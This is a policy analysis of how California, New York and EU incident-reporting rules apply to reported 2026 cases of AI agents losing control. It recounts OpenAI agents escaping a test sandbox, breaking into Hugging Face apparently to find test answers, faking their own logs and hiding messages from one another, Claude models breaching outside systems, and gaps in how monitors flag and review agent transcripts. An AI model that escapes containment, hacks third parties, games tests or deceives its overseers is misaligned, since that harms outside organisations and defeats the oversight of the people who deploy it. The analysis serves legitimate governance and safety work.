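| Access to weights, or their theft | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
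| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | Reportable outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summarised for the state in confidence |

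The narrower definitions were in the bill by 5 September 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, six days later, lists them among changes made to address opponents' concerns. Those changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

Removing property damage from the loss-of-control clause probably mattered most. When software breaks into a company, it nearly always costs that company money and very rarely injures anyone. The July draft set no minimum loss, so an agent that bought something without asking its user would arguably have triggered a report to the state. A modest financial threshold could have fixed that problem without requiring an injury.

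The two states also start the deadline at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the bill text published by the New York State Senate. Both states require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

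### Serious incidents and near misses in the EU Code

Commitment 9 of the EU Code requires signatories to track and report serious incidents throughout a model's life. Samwald and colleagues set the deadline for an initial report by the type of harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
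| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model's removal of its own weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The report must cover the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The developer must later add a root cause analysis, including which safeguards failed. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

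None of these categories uses the term "loss of control". Reports under them would still provide more information about it than reports under the state laws, which do use the term, because a cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is injured. If a model copied its weights to an outside server and did nothing there, the developer would probably have to report it to the AI Office within five days, though the developer could argue that the breach was not "serious". In California, the developer would have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer and met the other conditions.

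Under the Code, a developer doesn't have to report each near miss to the AI Office separately, but it must include any relevant pattern of near misses when it reports a serious incident. Under Measure 1.3, it must also reassess its whole safety framework if a near miss suggests that the risks from one of its models are no longer acceptable. The reassessment must cover whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has been following it.

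This duty extends to near misses and serious incidents involving "similar models", including other companies' models. A break-in by OpenAI's agents could therefore require Anthropic or Google to reassess its own framework. The state laws have no equivalent.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said its agents were responsible. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off, in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test.

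*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a panel set up by the UN General Assembly later called the episode an early warning of one route to loss of human control. No person had directed the individual steps. After OpenAI wiped a message board the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

Three of the four categories in SB 53 are easy to rule out because nobody was injured and the damage was far from catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition of the fourth, deception, and were unsure about all of them. Writing in July, they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything from OpenAI or had just used every available means to solve the task.

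Evidence of deception emerged in late August. METR's investigation found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reported. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack. Faking a log is hard to describe as anything but deception, so the deception condition now looks much easier to meet than it did in July.

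Commentators disagree about SB 53's exclusion for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading. It covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception that subverts the developer's controls, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

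The hardest condition to meet is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think that a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But the phrase can be read in two ways. If it means that the danger itself must have risen, the developer could argue that the model was just as dangerous before the incident. If it means that the incident must reveal a higher risk than was previously known, then agents escaping, coordinating and attacking a real company arguably meets it. The second reading makes more sense for a reporting rule, whose purpose is to collect evidence.

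These legal arguments all come from outsiders. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, gave the official position on 10 August, when he told a legislative hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither quoted statement identifies which condition the incident failed to meet. The hearing took place about two weeks before METR published its evidence of deception.

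His statement doesn't show whether OpenAI sent the state a report anyway. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, which doesn't name the authorities. The incident could also appear in the confidential summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the same office. Incident reports and these summaries are both exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed.

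The incident would very likely have been reportable under the July 2025 draft, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents in any ordinary sense and they had cost another company money. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered it too. That is plausible but less certain, because the bill's clause on autonomous behaviour also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm.

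The EU Code's five-day category fits the case well because it explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI knew of its models' involvement by 21 July, so its initial report would have been due by 26 July. The main dispute is whether the AI Act covers models in testing. The Code's reporting duty applies throughout "the entire model lifecycle", which supports the Commission's view that it does, but a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act on which it depends. Commissioner Virkkunen said publicly in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but this doesn't establish that the reports included the Hugging Face break-in or that OpenAI met the deadline.

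*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, classes the year's incidents as "bounded" loss of control, the middle degree on the scale Apollo published in 2025. That scale classed an easily contained event costing less than about $1.4 billion as a deviation, a lower degree. The known damage from the Hugging Face break-in was well below that threshold. The new classification makes sense only if it counts what the agents could have done, and whether to count that is also the main disagreement over what the state laws should cover.

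### Anthropic's breaches and other cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the live systems of three organisations, and it later found a fourth case, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe. The models had reached the internet from a test environment run by another company.

Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these breaches either, but this was the outlet's own conclusion, and it did not quote an official finding. The public accounts mention no injuries. The argument for the deception category is also weaker than in OpenAI's case, because reaching the internet from a badly isolated test does not require deceiving anyone. Under the EU Code, each breach could fall into the five-day category if it was serious. The dispute over models in testing may matter less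 here, since a developer testing a model it had already released could not rely on it to avoid reporting.

Four cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 35,000. At that rate, a tester would have to examine roughly 106,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The true rate must be higher among tests that gave a model any opportunity to escape, because many of the transcripts probably came from tests that did not. Still, the figure helps explain why a study of a few hundred runs could miss this behaviour.

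A case in Germany would test the EU rules more directly. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local also lists it among the incidents that SB 53 did not cover. Under the Code, the developer's duty to report would depend on when it learned that its model was involved and whether hijacking one website was a "serious" breach.

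If an agent got into a government health portal, such as Australia's Medicare portal, and read patients' records without changing anything, no one would suffer bodily injury, so the loss-of-control clause in the state laws would not apply. Nothing else in the definition would apply either, unless the agent had deceived its developer. In the EU, the privacy violation could fall into the 15-day category for fundamental rights, but that category concerns obligations under EU law, which might not protect patients in Australia. The five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches would fit better.

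### Incidents that nobody has discovered

Anthropic found its cases by searching old records. If it had not searched, it would have had nothing to report under any of the three rulebooks, because their deadlines all start with some form of knowledge. Similarly, OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

Automated monitoring helps only if someone follows up on what it flags. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitors flag around 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so reviewers presumably see many of the worst cases. Nobody has published a test of how often this process misses something serious.

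The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. The state laws require large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. A developer would meet this requirement more easily by looking only for the narrow set of events in the definition.

Staff who notice a problem early may also lack whistleblower protection. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticised the September 2025 changes for excluding most people who work at AI companies. Those excluded might well include a network engineer who spots strange traffic.

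Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty can discourage investigation. If a company has to share the results of a risk assessment but can choose how thorough it is, the easiest way to avoid an awkward report is to assess less. They recommend minimum requirements for assessments and anonymous, aggregated reporting, so that a company doesn't suffer for finding its own problems.

### Proposals to change the definitions

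On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI had not supported SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

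This would fix the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. It requires no injury, and the word "could" suggests that an attempt might count. But the proposal is tailored to the last incident and would miss some of the clearest examples of loss of control. If agents sabotaged their own developer's safety research, or copied themselves to a server that someone had legitimately rented, no third party's confidential information would be at risk, so the new wording would not apply.

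Arnold and Llerena propose a broader change that would make loss of control and model theft reportable even when nobody is harmed. An event would not have to involve "loss of control" or "deception" to be reportable, because both are so hard to prove. Reporting would depend mainly on whether an event was likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security.

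A broad rule could produce many reports of little value, because "unexpected" is vague and models misbehave often. METR found that they "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena reply that the reports could be short and periodic, and that regulators should have the power to adjust the categories as they learn. Their proposal fits the record of 2026 better than the current definition, under which OpenAI's lawyers would have to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone before the state could learn of the escape.

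California has few ways to make such changes without new legislation. The yearly review that SB 53 requires covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies have duties, not the definition of an incident, although Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The legislative session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, only ten days after OpenAI's request, and Politico had reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. New York may be able to move faster because its new office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation.

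KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that in early September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. These lawmakers come from the three states with reporting laws, yet they turned to a voluntary agreement. Pistillo and colleagues point to two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would give federal officials emergency powers over AI.

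Regulators have also used powers that don't depend on the incident definitions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. The EU's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October and November.

The public has relied mainly on what companies chose to reveal for details of the incidents. OpenAI let METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigate, but only for the 18 days of activity from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The root-cause analysis that the EU Code requires would cover some of this, but only the AI Office would receive it.

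### The incidents as a rival explanation

If a company did more work on loss of control in late 2026 than a year earlier, the laws are only one possible cause. Companies explained their changes mainly by citing the incidents and the growing power of their models.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reason given or reported | Account followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | Anthropic searches its evaluation transcripts | OpenAI's disclosure | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
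| August | OpenAI slows work on Astra, its next flagship model | Critical cyber risk | The Next Web |
| August | OpenAI starts to rewrite its safety rules | The agents' breakout | The Next Web |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks for a stronger SB 53 | The July break-in, which the law did not cover | The Next Web |
| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access | The pace of AI progress | Rosenbacke and colleagues |

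OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The Next Web mentions no legal duty behind either decision. In late September, OpenAI published its work on extending safety cases (formal safety arguments) to training runs, the stage at which the July incident happened.

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the companies were racing toward self-improving systems. These are signs of concern about the technology, though a resignation may leave a company with fewer people to study it.

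A company's stated reasons for a decision are imperfect evidence. Companies have good reason to present a safety measure as their own choice, and OpenAI's critics suspected it of using the pause to advertise how powerful its models were. A legal duty can also influence a decision without appearing in the announcement. Measure 1.3 of the EU Code would probably have required OpenAI to reassess its framework after the break-in, so alarm, compliance with the Code, or both could explain the promised rewrite.

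The timing is some evidence that the incidents, rather than the reporting rules, prompted the burst of changes. The EU duties had applied for almost a year and SB 53 for more than six months when the break-in became public, and the changes came only afterwards. However, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure and three days after Anthropic's. A company that expected questions from a regulator with new powers to impose fines also had a reason to search its records that summer, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of the new powers.

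The content of the changes is better evidence. The EU list gives harmful manipulation the same compulsory status as loss of control, so a company responding mainly to the list should have strengthened its work on both. But the changes after July concerned sandboxes, monitoring, outside evaluators and cyber risk, as one would expect if companies were reacting to agents that had escaped and hacked someone.

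Two incidents give a rough idea of how much OpenAI's monitoring may have improved. In May, its engineers saw signs of unauthorised activity that the company took about two months to understand. In a more recent incident, which OpenAI disclosed and Pistillo and colleagues describe, its monitoring system flagged an agent's misbehaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run still took another two and a half hours. The later incident may simply have been easier to recognise.

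The laws could still have affected how companies responded. Both state laws required, or would soon require, large developers to plan for incidents, and the EU Code required signatories to set up ways to track them. That work would have made it easier for companies to search their records or bring in investigators. Some of the later commitments also built on voluntary work from before the summer. METR spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring in March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in became public.
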